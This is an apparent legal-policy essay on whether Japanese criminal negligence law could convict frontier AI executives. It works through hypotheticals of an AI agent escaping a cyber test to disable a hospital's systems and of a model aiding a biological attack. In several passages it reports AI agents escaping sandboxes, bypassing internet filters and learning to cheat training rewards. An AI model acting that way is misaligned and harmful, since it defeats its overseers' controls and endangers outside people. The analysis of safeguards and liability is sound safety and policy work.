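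According to that passage, a chain of events can be foreseeable as a whole if each link, described somewhat abstractly, was foreseeable, even if the chain looks freakish when one considers only its beginning and end. Hihara attributes the passage to the court, but it seems to come from one justice's separate opinion, which would give it less authority.

This method would help a prosecutor in case A, because each step from the escape to the patient's death is fairly easy to imagine. But it can make remote disasters look more likely than they are, because a judge who approves the steps one at a time might not notice how improbable the whole chain is. If a chain has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%.

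### The passengers in the back of the truck

Courts may also describe the victims in general terms. In a case the Supreme Court decided on 14 March 1989, a man drove a small truck at about 65 kilometres an hour where the limit was 30. He lost control and hit a signal pole. The crash injured the passenger beside him and killed two people in the open back, who had climbed in without his knowledge. The court held that anyone driving so recklessly could recognise that he might cause some accident involving death or injury, and it upheld his conviction for both deaths.

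The decision is less helpful on whether a defendant must foresee how an accident happens, because the ways a speeding truck can kill people are well known. In *AI技術を巡る刑法的問題の概説と解決の試み*, Nezu (根津, 2021) writes that several recent decisions can be read as accepting foresight of an abstract result as enough. Nezu reports that academics have strongly criticized these decisions because negligence is supposed to be an exceptional ground for punishment. Nezu also finds it ironic that, if vague foresight were enough, people would need to be more careful in a self-driving car than in an ordinary one.

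The courts may have been severe with the truck driver and the Ikoma installer because each had already ignored an obvious precaution. The driver was speeding, and the installer had left out a required part. JR West's presidents, whom the courts acquitted, had broken no such rule. AI executives would be in a weaker position if they had ignored a recognised safeguard than if they had merely released a model whose behaviour nobody fully understood.

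### Can a programmer foresee an accident years later?

In 2024 the chair of a Digital Agency working group on automated driving told Takeyoshi Imai (今井), a criminal law scholar, that a programmer cannot possibly foresee the particular circumstances of a later accident. The chair therefore asked how the law should treat foreseeability, especially after the truck decision.

Imai started from the view that criminal law exists to give people an incentive to avoid causing harm. When designing a self-driving car, the programmer should use the available data to list the kinds of accident peculiar to such cars and estimate the probability of each. Multiplying that probability by the cost of the injuries gives the expected loss. The programmer must then build in measures sufficient to prevent that loss. Imai argued that a programmer who has done this could not have foreseen an injury that happens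 years later, and is not negligent.

Imai gave the example of a road on which the designers expect injuries with a probability of 5% and take precautions to match that risk. By the time the car drives there, the probability has risen to 15%, and an accident happens. He did not say whether these figures referred to a single journey or a longer period, but either way the expected loss has tripled. If an injury costs 100 million yen, the expected loss has risen from 5 million yen to 15 million.

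Imai conceded that a court might convict the programmer under the truck decision, but called that result unjust. He thinks the Supreme Court borrowed its reasoning from the law of intent, under which a person who tries to kill one victim and hits another still intended to kill. Imai traces this reasoning to the old *versari* doctrine, which holds anyone who takes part in something unlawful responsible for all its results, however unexpected. Modern criminal law is supposed to consider fault separately for each act, and he said scholars had been making a strong case against the doctrine for more than 30 years.

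But Imai allowed that failing to change the program after the design is finished may be negligent if people learn that the expected loss on road A has risen and the change would be possible and easy. He insisted that courts should reach this conclusion only after refusing to apply the truck decision too readily to self-driving cars.

His earlier article, *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* (Imai 2021), places the duty to make such a change on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which for a faulty driving system is the person who writes its algorithm. He borrows a test from the economic analysis of accident law, under which people should keep spending on safety as long as the next yen reduces the expected loss by more than one yen. An algorithm writer who has taken all the care that the technology of the time allows is not negligent, even if the system later kills someone.

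Imai's answer is sensible about what programmers should do, but it is odd to say that they could not foresee the accident. A programmer who lists a type of accident and guards against it has foreseen it. It seems better to say that the programmer took the care the law required.

The method also gives strange results for catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people has the same expected loss, ten lives, as an accident certain to kill ten. The method could require expensive precautions against a danger that the TEPCO judges would have considered too uncertain to be foreseeable. Frontier developers also lack the accident records that carmakers have, and a rating such as "low" can't be multiplied by a number of deaths to calculate an expected loss.

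The exception for easy later changes is more useful. In case A, the developer learned after designing its tests that agents can escape them. If it could easily have fixed the isolation but carried on as before, Imai's reasoning would support a charge even without the truck decision. The same would apply in case B if the company knew that users were getting past a filter it could easily fix. Learning of a rare misuse only after the attack would not be enough.

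### When nobody can explain what went wrong

Investigators eventually worked out how the Ikoma fire had started, but they may never find out how an AI system caused harm. Nezu cites Japanese transport ministry figures showing 340 reports of trouble with automatic brakes in 2017. In 88 cases the brakes had not worked properly, and 72 of these led to accidents. Manufacturers who read such figures know that some brakes will fail, but they may not know why.

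Nezu discusses a test drive in November 2016, when a salesman told a customer not to brake so he could experience the automatic system. It was raining lightly and getting dark. The system did not respond, and the car hit the one in front and injured a couple. Police referred the customer, the salesman and the dealership's manager to prosecutors.

Nezu then supposes that the weather is clear, the car in front stops too suddenly for any human to react, and the automatic brake fails for an unknown reason. In Nezu's view, nobody could prove negligence by the manufacturer or the seller. This is consistent with the Ikoma decision, because the court there knew exactly what the installer had done wrong. An AI system's opacity helps the developer most when it hides the developer's own mistake. In case A the alleged mistake would be the decision to continue the tests, which is easy to identify even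 if nobody can explain the agent's behaviour.

The law of causation makes a similar distinction. In the German leather spray case, the court held that nobody needed to identify the harmful substance once the evidence had ruled out every other explanation. Hihara objects that judges can rule out only the causes they know about, and that if they rely too heavily on elimination, they stop giving the accused the benefit of the doubt.

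A prosecutor has a more serious problem when something other than the AI may have caused the harm. Hihara (日原, 2023), in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（4・完）*, considers an AI system that damages data after a hacker breaks into it. If nobody can tell whether the hacker or the system's own learning caused the damage, the hacker is guilty of an attempt at most. Article 211 does not cover attempts, so the executives in case A would be acquitted if criminals had also been inside the hospital's network and nobody could tell from the records who had disabled the systems.

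Hihara proposes building AI whose actions people can explain afterwards. This would help prosecutors, but Hihara argues it would also protect manufacturers, because courts may otherwise hold them responsible without establishing in detail what happened.

### Does the AI's own decision break the chain?

An AI agent that breaks out of a test does something its developer did not order. If a human employee had caused deaths by acting on his own initiative, the company's executives would have a fairly good argument that they were his responsibility.

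The driver's lawyers in the Yokohama case made a version of this argument, saying that the court should treat the driver-assistance system's malfunction like a third person's intervening act. The car was going about 13 kilometres an hour when it was 46 metres from the motorcycle, and then accelerated to as much as 38. The judges accepted that the accident might have been less serious without the acceleration, but they refused to treat the system like a third person. An alert driver could have braked in time as late as 19 metres from the motorcycle, and the duty to stop driving when drowsy existed partly because the system might fail.

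Imai criticises the judges for not calculating which cause was more probable. In one hypothetical, the driver has a 40% chance of falling asleep and the system has a 20% chance of malfunctioning. He also assumes how often each leads to sudden acceleration and death. He then uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given evidence, to calculate that, if someone dies, there is about a 60% chance that the driver was asleep. On those figures, he would accept that the driver caused the death.

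With lower starting probabilities of 25% and 15%, he reports 53% and thinks a conviction would be doubtful. But his formula gives about 45%, which would favour the driver even more.

But the calculation does not measure what Imai needs. The driver admitted falling asleep, so the chance that he was asleep was 100%. The dispute was about whether his sleep contributed to the death, which may have required both the sleep and the malfunction. In case A, the agent's decision to attack and the executives' decision to continue the tests could likewise both have been necessary. The question would be whether the tests' safeguards were meant to protect people from decisions like the agent's, and they plainly were.

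Nezu proposes changing the law so that courts would treat a self-driving system as a responsible actor, by a legal fiction, and attribute an accident to it first. This would protect manufacturers and users from punishment in most cases. Nezu worries that without the fiction, engineers who carefully study unknown risks may increase their own chance of conviction, since they can no longer say that the danger never occurred to them.

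Even under Nezu's proposal, manufacturers could be guilty if they installed a sensor they knew to be defective, or wrote programs that were clearly careless by the standards of the day. The executives in case A might well fall within a similar exception, because they knew about the earlier escapes. Nezu admits that the proposal is tentative and may not fit existing court decisions.

Hihara rejects punishing AI, partly because people could then avoid responsibility by blaming it. Hihara compares the main theories of what counts as an act in criminal law and concludes that today's AI can hardly satisfy any of them, because it forms no will of its own. Under current law, the agent in case A would probably count as a danger the developer had to control, so the developer's executives could not argue in their defence that someone else did it.

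### What the Winny case decided

In case B, someone else actually caused the harm. The best-known Japanese case on a software developer's liability for users' crimes concerns Winny, a file-sharing program that Isamu Kaneko released for free in 2002. Two users shared games and films without permission, and prosecutors charged Kaneko with aiding their copyright infringement. The Kyoto District Court fined him 1.5 million yen in 2006, and the Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009.

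The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 19 December 2011. It held that a developer is not guilty just because he knows that people might use his software to infringe copyright and they then do so. The prosecution had to prove one of two situations:

- A specific infringement was about to happen, and the developer knew this, accepted it and released the software anyway.
- It was highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtained the software would use it to infringe copyright, and the developer knew and accepted this.

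The court thought the facts about Winny's users fitted the second situation, since surveys suggested that around 40% of the files in circulation infringed copyright. But the prosecution had not proved that Kaneko, who had told users not to exchange illegal files, recognised and accepted infringement on that scale.

Kaneko's case concerned intent because aiding another person's crime is an offence in Japan only if it is intentional. Prosecutors could not charge him with negligence instead, because copyright infringement has no negligent form. Causing death does have one, so a prosecutor in case B could charge the executives under Article 211 for their own negligence without treating them as the attacker's accomplices.

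A charge of aiding the attack would almost certainly fail under the Winny test, because hardly any users of a frontier model want to make biological weapons and the executives would rarely know of a specific attack in advance. A possible exception is a case where the company's monitoring had shown them a user's plan and they had let him continue. Defence counsel would also cite Winny against the negligence charge, arguing that Article 211 should not punish developers for general risks of misuse that the Supreme Court refused to punish as aiding. That argument has some force, but Winny was a copyright case, and judges may demand more care from people whose products could help someone kill.

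### When someone else chooses to kill

Nezu's starting point is the usual one, that the law does not normally attribute harm to someone earlier in the chain of events if the person who directly causes it is free and responsible. Hihara, relying on German writing about product liability, says a manufacturer is not responsible when a user deliberately misuses the product. An attacker who plans a massacre is about as free and responsible as anyone can be, so these principles favour the executives in case B.

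The Supreme Court reached a result of this kind in 1967. A driver had carelessly hit a cyclist, who landed on the roof of the car. The driver drove on without noticing him, and a passenger then pulled him off the moving car. Nobody could tell whether the collision or the fall from the roof had caused the fatal injury. The court held that ordinary experience would not lead anyone to expect a passenger to do this, and it did not hold the driver responsible for the death.

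Other people's crimes do not always have this effect. In 2001 a fire in a building in Tokyo's Kabukicho district killed 44 people. Investigators suspected arson but never caught anyone. In 2008 the Tokyo District Court still convicted five people who had been responsible for the building or its businesses. Goods had blocked the stairs, and fire doors had failed to close. Clear stairs and working fire doors protect people whoever starts the fire. The Paloma water heater case, which involved dangerous repairs, supports the same conclusion.

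Case B partly resembles the Kabukicho fire. A developer installs filters against dangerous biological requests because it expects that some people may try to misuse its model, so it could hardly say that such an attempt was as unexpected as the passenger's behaviour in 1967. But fire can spread from many causes, whereas a biological attack requires a skilled and determined criminal. The law also required the building's safety equipment, while a developer may have installed its filters voluntarily.

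The prosecutor would then have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the deaths. Hihara cites a Supreme Court decision of 15 December 1989 about a man who had injected a girl with stimulants and left her in a hotel room without calling for help. The court found that prompt treatment would have saved her in "eight or nine cases out of ten", and took this to mean that her rescue was certain beyond a reasonable doubt.

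That standard is hard to meet in case B, because the attacker might have obtained the same help from another company's model or a specialist, or succeeded without help. Trials that compare groups with and without a model can measure how much it helps on average, but not what this attacker would have managed alone. The prosecutor would need something closer to a record of the attack, including the attacker's failed attempts before using the model, the answers that solved the problem, and evidence that no other source would have supplied those answers in time.

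## What precaution would the law have required?

How foreseeable a danger must be depends on the precaution that the prosecutor says the accused should have taken. In the TEPCO case, the precaution was shutting down a nuclear plant, and the judges wanted strong grounds for such a drastic step. In case A, where an agent escapes from a cyber test and disables a hospital's systems, the prosecutor could choose a much less burdensome precaution.

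The table lists the main precautions the law might have required, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The strength of warning needed to require each one is inferred from the decided cases.

| Precaution | Main cost | Warning probably needed | Effect in case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating test systems | Engineering time, slower research | One similar escape, or a known gap in the isolation | Prevents the deaths if the isolation holds |
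| Monitoring agents | Computing power, false alarms | One similar escape | Prevents the deaths if someone stops the agent in time |
| Restricting access | Lost customers, interrupted work | Tests showing a dangerous ability | None, because the developer itself is running the agent |
| Delaying release | Lost revenue, lost ground to competitors | Tests showing a dangerous ability, and doubts about the safeguards | None, because the agent escapes during testing |
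| Halting tests or training | Delay to research | Repeated escapes that repairs have not stopped | Halting the tests prevents the deaths; halting other training may not |
| Withdrawing a model | Little if it is unreleased, a great deal if many people rely on it | Strong evidence of danger to life that no smaller step would remove | Prevents the deaths if it is the model under test |

### Isolating the tests

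Isolation is the obvious first choice in case A, because the developer already knows which kind of test its agents escape from.

Some of the missing measures were simple. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the three intrusions it disclosed in July, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic now asks evaluators to cut off the internet by default, to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape beforehand under close supervision. An executive who knew of these measures and approved a cyber test without them would struggle to argue that they cost too much.

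No Japanese statute requires these measures, but courts have convicted people for omitting precautions that no statute required. On the night of 13 May 1972, a fire broke out in the Sennichi department store building in Osaka, on the third floor, where electricians were working. Nobody found out how it started. The store had closed, but a cabaret on the seventh floor was still open, and smoke rose into it through a lift shaft, stairs and a ventilation duct. The fire killed 118 people and injured 42.

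The store's fire manager argued that no law obliged him to keep the fire shutters closed at night. The Supreme Court of Japan held in 1990 that the company had to do what it could to stop a fire spreading, whatever the statutes required, because the sales floors were full of combustible goods and almost nobody was there to watch them. It required the company only to close the third-floor shutters that the electricians did not need open, post a guard who could quickly shut another if fire broke out, and have a way of warning the cabaret, which all the guards forgot to telephone on the night of the fire.

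A similar duty in an AI test would be to close every connection the test does not need, have someone ready to cut off the rest, and be able to warn outsiders quickly. The Sennichi decision suggests that a court could impose this duty based on a fairly general danger, because the steps are small and interfere little with the work.

The developer's best argument would be that isolation might have failed anyway. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a flaw nobody had known about. If the agent in case A did the same, the prosecutor would have to prove that the stronger isolation would have stopped it. If the agent used a connection someone had left open, that would be easy to prove.

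### Monitoring, and who has to arrange it

Monitoring can work even when isolation fails. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

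An hour might be too long in case A, since an agent already inside a hospital's network could do fatal damage in that time. Much would depend on when the monitor first detected something. At Hugging Face, that might have been more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic has built a detector that blocks a suspected escape before the model can carry it out, which would protect the hospital better if it detected the attempt.

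Monitoring also depends on people, who can misjudge an alert. The case over the 1973 fire at the Taiyo department store in Kumamoto, which killed 104 people, suggests that a court would be fairly lenient with someone who did. A floor manager there saw what looked like one burning cardboard box on the stairs. He sent for extinguishers and began moving boxes, when he should have ordered the fire shutter closed at once. The fire reached the shop about a minute later. The Supreme Court of Japan acquitted him in 1991 because he had done what he could in the circumstances and his mistake was clear only in hindsight.

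The court also acquitted a board member who was head of personnel, and a junior employee whom the company had registered as its fire manager. The junior employee had no subordinates and could do little on his own authority except check and refill extinguishers. He had told the head of personnel that he lacked the necessary rank. In the court's view, the duty to organise fire prevention normally rests on the representative director who runs the company, not on the board as a whole.

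At a frontier developer, this would point towards the executive who decides how the company tests its models. Someone with "safety" in their job title but no power to stop a test or pay for a monitor would have much the same defence as Taiyo's nominal fire manager. Board members could also rely on the decision unless they had a particular reason to think the chief executive could not be trusted with the task.

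More testing before release is a less promising precaution. After investigating the intrusions, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A prosecutor who argued that the company should have tested more would have to identify a test that would have revealed the problem. This is difficult because the company's own specialists say such behaviour is still hard to find.

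### Restricting access or delaying release

Restricting public access is a middle course between releasing a model freely and withholding it. It would not protect the patients in case A, but it might matter in case B, the biological attack. A developer that gave everyone the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in Astra and Mythos would be doing less than its main competitors, whereas JR West was already doing more than most railways.

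Restrictions can still disrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A court would have to weigh such interruptions against the danger, but they are minor compared with a loss of electricity. Because restrictions are milder than a ban, test results showing a dangerous ability might be enough to require restrictions but not to forbid release.

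A duty to delay release needs stronger grounds, because delay deprives everyone of the model. The duty would be easiest to establish if the company's own tests had shown that a safeguard failed and the company could have repaired it within weeks. An open-ended delay, until someone solves the problem of misaligned AI, would need much stronger grounds.

### Stopping the tests or the training

TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, but a frontier developer has no such duty to train models, and pausing a training run doesn't interrupt anyone's service. If courts weigh an activity's value against its danger, as Maeda thinks, it should be much easier to require a developer to halt a cyber test than to require a utility to close a power plant. Defence counsel could reply that the tests protect the public by showing what a model can do. That argument supports continuing safe tests, but only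 weakly supports running a test that the company cannot contain.

If prosecutors charged a failure to halt in case A, the best halt to choose would be the narrowest, which is suspending the company's cyber tests until it had repaired the isolation. With the tests suspended, the agent would not have been running and the patients would have lived. Anthropic took roughly this step in the summer of 2026, when it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones.

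A halt to training would be harder to connect to the deaths, though some evidence supports a connection. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while the version before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious. During a freeze on changes in April, Anthropic had found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was then using.

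A prosecutor could argue on this basis that the company should have stopped training until it had repaired the faults. But Anthropic only suspects that cheating in training contributed to its real incidents, and it does not think the cheating was the sole cause. As in the Mitsubishi case, the prosecutor would have to prove causation, here by showing that the faulty training made this agent attack the hospital.

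Withdrawing a model can be trivial or extremely disruptive. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Deactivating it probably inconvenienced hardly anyone outside the company. Switching off a model that hospitals use every day could endanger patients. The prosecutor would then face an argument like TEPCO's about the electricity supply, and would need evidence strong enough to justify the risk to patients.

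### Whether the pauses of 2026 prove a duty

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 makes it much harder for an executive to argue that a halt was impossible because competitors would have overtaken the company. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it released Astra 16 days later.

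OpenAI stopped work again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Days later it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

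Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, and some were still closed at the end of August. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

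These decisions are good evidence that a large developer can stop for weeks, at considerable expense, and stay in business. They are weaker evidence that it could survive a halt lasting years, which might well let competitors take its place. In case A, the prosecutor's argument requires only a halt of weeks.

They don't prove that the law required anyone to stop. A company may do more than its legal duty, and if a court treated every voluntary precaution as compulsory, it would punish the most careful companies first. Timing also matters, since the JR West court did not judge the presidents by a method of identifying dangerous curves that the transport ministry adopted only after the derailment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested in August that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over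 cyber concerns. An executive on trial for a decision made in May 2026 could fairly say that no such practice existed then.

An executive who made the same decision a year later would be in a weaker position. JR West could point out that a large majority of railways had not fitted automatic stops on curves. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and two of the most prominent have now stopped tests or training after an escape. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially useful to a prosecutor because it was a response to one model's test results, not to general fears about AI, and no deaths had been reported. If another developer released a model after similar results, its executives would have to explain why they thought the model was safe.

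### Breaking or rewriting one's own policy

A safety framework is a standard that a developer sets for itself, and prosecutors would ask whether the developer had followed it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most awkward example. Axios recounts that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

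American law offers some support for treating such documents as binding in practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in negligence suits, because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was usual. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault after comparing the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

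That reasoning would not carry over easily to a Japanese criminal court. In the JR West case, the judges gave weight to what most railways did. The company had also allegedly made a practice of fitting automatic stops on curves as tight as the one at Amagasaki, which is something like a self-set standard, but the Supreme Court of Japan still found no duty to fit one there.

The decision does not settle what happens when a company knowingly ignores its own rule, since JR West was still carrying out the work. Suppose that, after an escape, a developer adopted a rule that nobody may run a cyber test until a second team has checked the isolation. An executive waives the rule to save a week, and the agent in case A escapes through a gap that the check would have found. Breaking the rule would not in itself be a crime, because a company's internal rules are not criminal law. But the rule would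 show that the company knew of the danger and had a workable remedy, so the prosecutor would have little left to prove about the precaution.

Breach of a broad promise would be much weaker evidence. A commitment to pause if abilities outgrow controls doesn't specify which test to stop or when, so an executive could argue in good faith that the point for pausing had not been reached.

Weakening a policy should not change the legal standard in either direction. Executives who delete a pledge still owe any duty that Article 211 already imposed, and the deletion injures nobody unless the company then omits a precaution that would have saved someone. The old text would still be evidence that the company once thought a pause workable. The reason for the change could help the defence if the charge were a failure to stop developing powerful AI altogether. It is irrelevant in case A, because the defendant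 company's own agent entered the hospital and competitors' plans had nothing to do with it. Anthropic paused some of its training months after dropping the pledge, and a court would probably learn more from that conduct than from either version of the policy.

### When a statute has already named the precaution

General awareness of danger was enough to convict in two well-known hotel fires. In November 1980, a construction worker was cutting an iron fence with a torch beside the Kawaji Prince Hotel in Tochigi Prefecture when the flame entered a gap in the bathhouse wall. Smoke spread through the new building, along the connecting passages and up the stairs of the old building. Forty-five people died and 22 were injured.

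In 1990 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of the woman who ran the hotel with her husband. She had not appointed a fire manager, drawn up a fire plan or held a drill. Building regulations required smoke-activated fire doors in the passages and fire-resistant barriers around the stairs, and she knew from official recommendations that these would protect the guests. The court found that the doors and barriers would have kept smoke out of the old building for at least about half an hour, long enough for trained staff to lead everyone there to safety.

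A guest's cigarette set fire to a bed on the ninth floor of the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo early on 8 February 1982, and the fire killed 32 people and injured 24. The law had required the hotel to install sprinklers, or fire-resistant compartments in their place, by the end of March 1979, two months before the accused became its president. Fire officials inspected the building about twice a year, and from July 1979 they pressed the hotel almost every month to finish the work. The president had the money for the work but put profit first. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld his conviction in 1993.

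Neither defendant had any warning of a fire on a particular day or from a particular cause. In both cases the court reasoned that the accused could "easily" foresee deaths because a hotel open to the public day and night always carries some danger of fire, and they knew the precautions were missing. The JR West presidents could have foreseen a derailment in much the same general way. For Justice Onuki, the difference was that the law already required hotels to install the equipment. Once lawmakers have decided that a danger justifies a particular expense, the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the accused received a warning strong enough to justify it.

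The Sennichi decision shows that negligence does not always depend on a statute requiring the precaution. A statute matters most when the precaution is expensive, as sprinklers throughout a large hotel are, and the only warning is general. Many precautions against AI catastrophe fit both conditions. If Japanese law required developers to isolate cyber tests in a specified way, an executive who knew that the isolation was missing could be guilty even if there had been no earlier escape. Even the general public warnings would then help show that he understood why the rule existed.

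### Could EU or Japanese AI law play that part?

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, is the nearest thing to a fire code for frontier AI. It requires companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, including risks that arise during development. They must also test the models, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Kierans and colleagues explain that under Article 51 the law presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty therefore applies to a type of model even without a specific warning, much as the sprinkler rule applied to a type of building.

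But Article 55's duty to "mitigate" is less definite than a duty to install sprinklers. It could mean a filter, a delay or a complete halt. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more detailed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, which commits them to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. Each company still chooses its own limit, so much of what the code requires of it comes from its own safety framework.

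A Japanese court would also have to decide what weight to give a foreign statute. The hotel cases concerned duties under Japanese law, and the JR West court considered Japanese regulations and the practice of Japanese railways. Article 55 addresses risks to the Union, not to patients in Japan, and it may not cover the model in case A if that is a research model the company never meant to release. A breach of Article 55 would therefore be unlikely to establish a duty under Japanese law by itself.

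It could still be valuable evidence. A developer cannot test a model for European users only, so measures the company had to take for the European market would also have protected the Japanese hospital at no extra cost. An executive whose company had described those measures to European regulators could not easily claim that he did not know of them or that they were impracticable.

Japan's own AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires very little. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalties. The government is to draw up guidelines, investigate cases where misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The separate *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in 2024, recommend that developers of advanced systems identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life,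 but following them is voluntary.

None of this resembles a rule requiring fire doors in a particular passage. The government might come closer to one by using its power to give guidance. The Hotel New Japan's president had no real defence, partly because officials had repeatedly told the hotel what was missing. If a ministry wrote to a developer that its cyber tests lacked adequate isolation, and the developer carried on as before, prosecutors could use the letter in much the same way at trial, even though it was not a binding order.

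Justice Kusano's separate opinion in the TEPCO case suggests another precaution, telling an authority that can act. TEPCO took more than two years and ten months to report the 2008 tsunami calculation to the government, finally doing so four days before the disaster. Kusano thought that if TEPCO had reported it promptly, the minister might have ordered the company to protect the plant. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until the protective work was complete, so they might all have been idle when the tsunami arrived. The Supreme Court of Japan did not adopt this theory, and Kusano himself said that whether the government would have given the order promptly needed careful study.

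The theory requires an authority that can stop the activity. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market or withdraw it, though that might not stop a test inside a company in California. The AI Promotion Act gives no Japanese authority even that power, so a prosecutor in case A could not show that an earlier report to the Japanese government would have led to an order halting the tests.

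## Would the risk of prosecution make developers write less?

The decided cases give executives a reason to avoid precise knowledge. A test result showing a specific danger in a specific model could help convict an executive who read it, while signing a general warning about extinction almost certainly could not. An executive who feared a Japanese prosecution would therefore gain most by suppressing the documents that are most useful to regulators, hospitals and other developers. The company could decide not to run tests, not to record the results, not to publish them, or to publish them in vaguer words.

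### What a prosecutor could still find

Refusing to publish gives the least protection, because Japanese police investigating a death can search premises, seize documents and question suspects and witnesses (Starkey and Maeda, *Doctor as criminal*, 2010, a study of criminal cases against medical staff). (Shoichi Maeda is a health researcher, not the Maeda who wrote about the TEPCO decision.) TEPCO was slow to disclose its 2008 tsunami calculation, but the calculation still became central evidence at the executives' trial. Secrecy would protect an American developer's staff somewhat better, because Japanese police cannot seize records in California and would have to ask the American authorities for them.

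Secrecy can also weaken a defendant's position, as the Mitsubishi decision showed. An executive who does not publish a risk assessment cannot argue that others had the chance to protect themselves.

Vaguer wording may also fail to protect developers, because a prosecutor who obtains the test results can compare them with the published summary. A large gap would suggest that someone understood the danger and chose not to describe it. But vague wording may protect a chief executive who sees only the summary and can normally rely on it. If staff soften the language before the report reaches him, the underlying records may prove that they knew of the danger but not that he did.

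If nobody writes the results down, the prosecutor has to rely mainly on testimony. Tests of AI models usually leave computer logs, and the people who ran the tests can describe what they saw and whom they told. But memories fade, and staff who fear prosecution may refuse to answer. The prosecutor must prove what each defendant knew at the time of the decision, which is much harder without a dated message.

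If a developer never runs a test, investigators have no result to find. The prosecutor would have to argue that failing to test was itself negligent, and then prove what the test would have shown. The Mitsubishi decision gives some support for the first step, but Mitsubishi already had a series of broken hubs to investigate. Without earlier failures, an executive who had skipped a test would be hard to convict. Not testing is therefore the best legal protection of the four, but it is also the worst for the public because a company can't repair a fault it hasn't found.

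A frontier developer could hardly stop testing altogether, because it needs to know what its product can do. But it could more easily skip the test most likely to produce an alarming result, and outsiders might never notice.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Without further testing, a new model has a 1% chance of causing a fatal event. Testing it and acting on the result cuts that chance to 0.6%. But the tests leave a record. If the event happens anyway, that record raises the executive's chance of being charged from 5% to 30%.

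| | No test | Test and act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal event | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chance of prosecution after such an event | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that the event happens and prosecution follows | 0.05% | 0.18% |

Across 1,000 releases of this kind, testing would prevent four of the ten expected fatal events. Yet the executive's chance of prosecution would more than triple, from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 560.

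The result depends on the record raising the chance of a charge from 5% to 30%. If it raised the chance only to 8%, the executive would be slightly safer for having tested. Testing would also be safer for the executive if prosecutors took a tougher view of executives who did not test, so that their chance of a charge after a fatal event rose above 18%.

A record of careful work should help an executive who is charged avoid conviction. Suppose courts convict 80% of executives tried after skipping the tests, but only 20% of those tried after testing and acting on the results. The risk of conviction is then 0.04% without testing and 0.036% with it. On these figures, an executive who fears only conviction should test. But testing also makes a trial more likely, so an executive who fears arrest and a long trial should not. That fear is reasonable, since the Supreme Court's final decision in the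 TEPCO case came 14 years after the disaster.

### Does liability discourage testing or reward it?

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Companies that make dangerous products often have reasons not to test them. Once they find worrying evidence, they have reasons not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or look for more. He accepts that the market creates much of this pressure, because bad news about a product harms the company's reputation. Lawsuits add to the pressure because a written record can help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. In American courts, such knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

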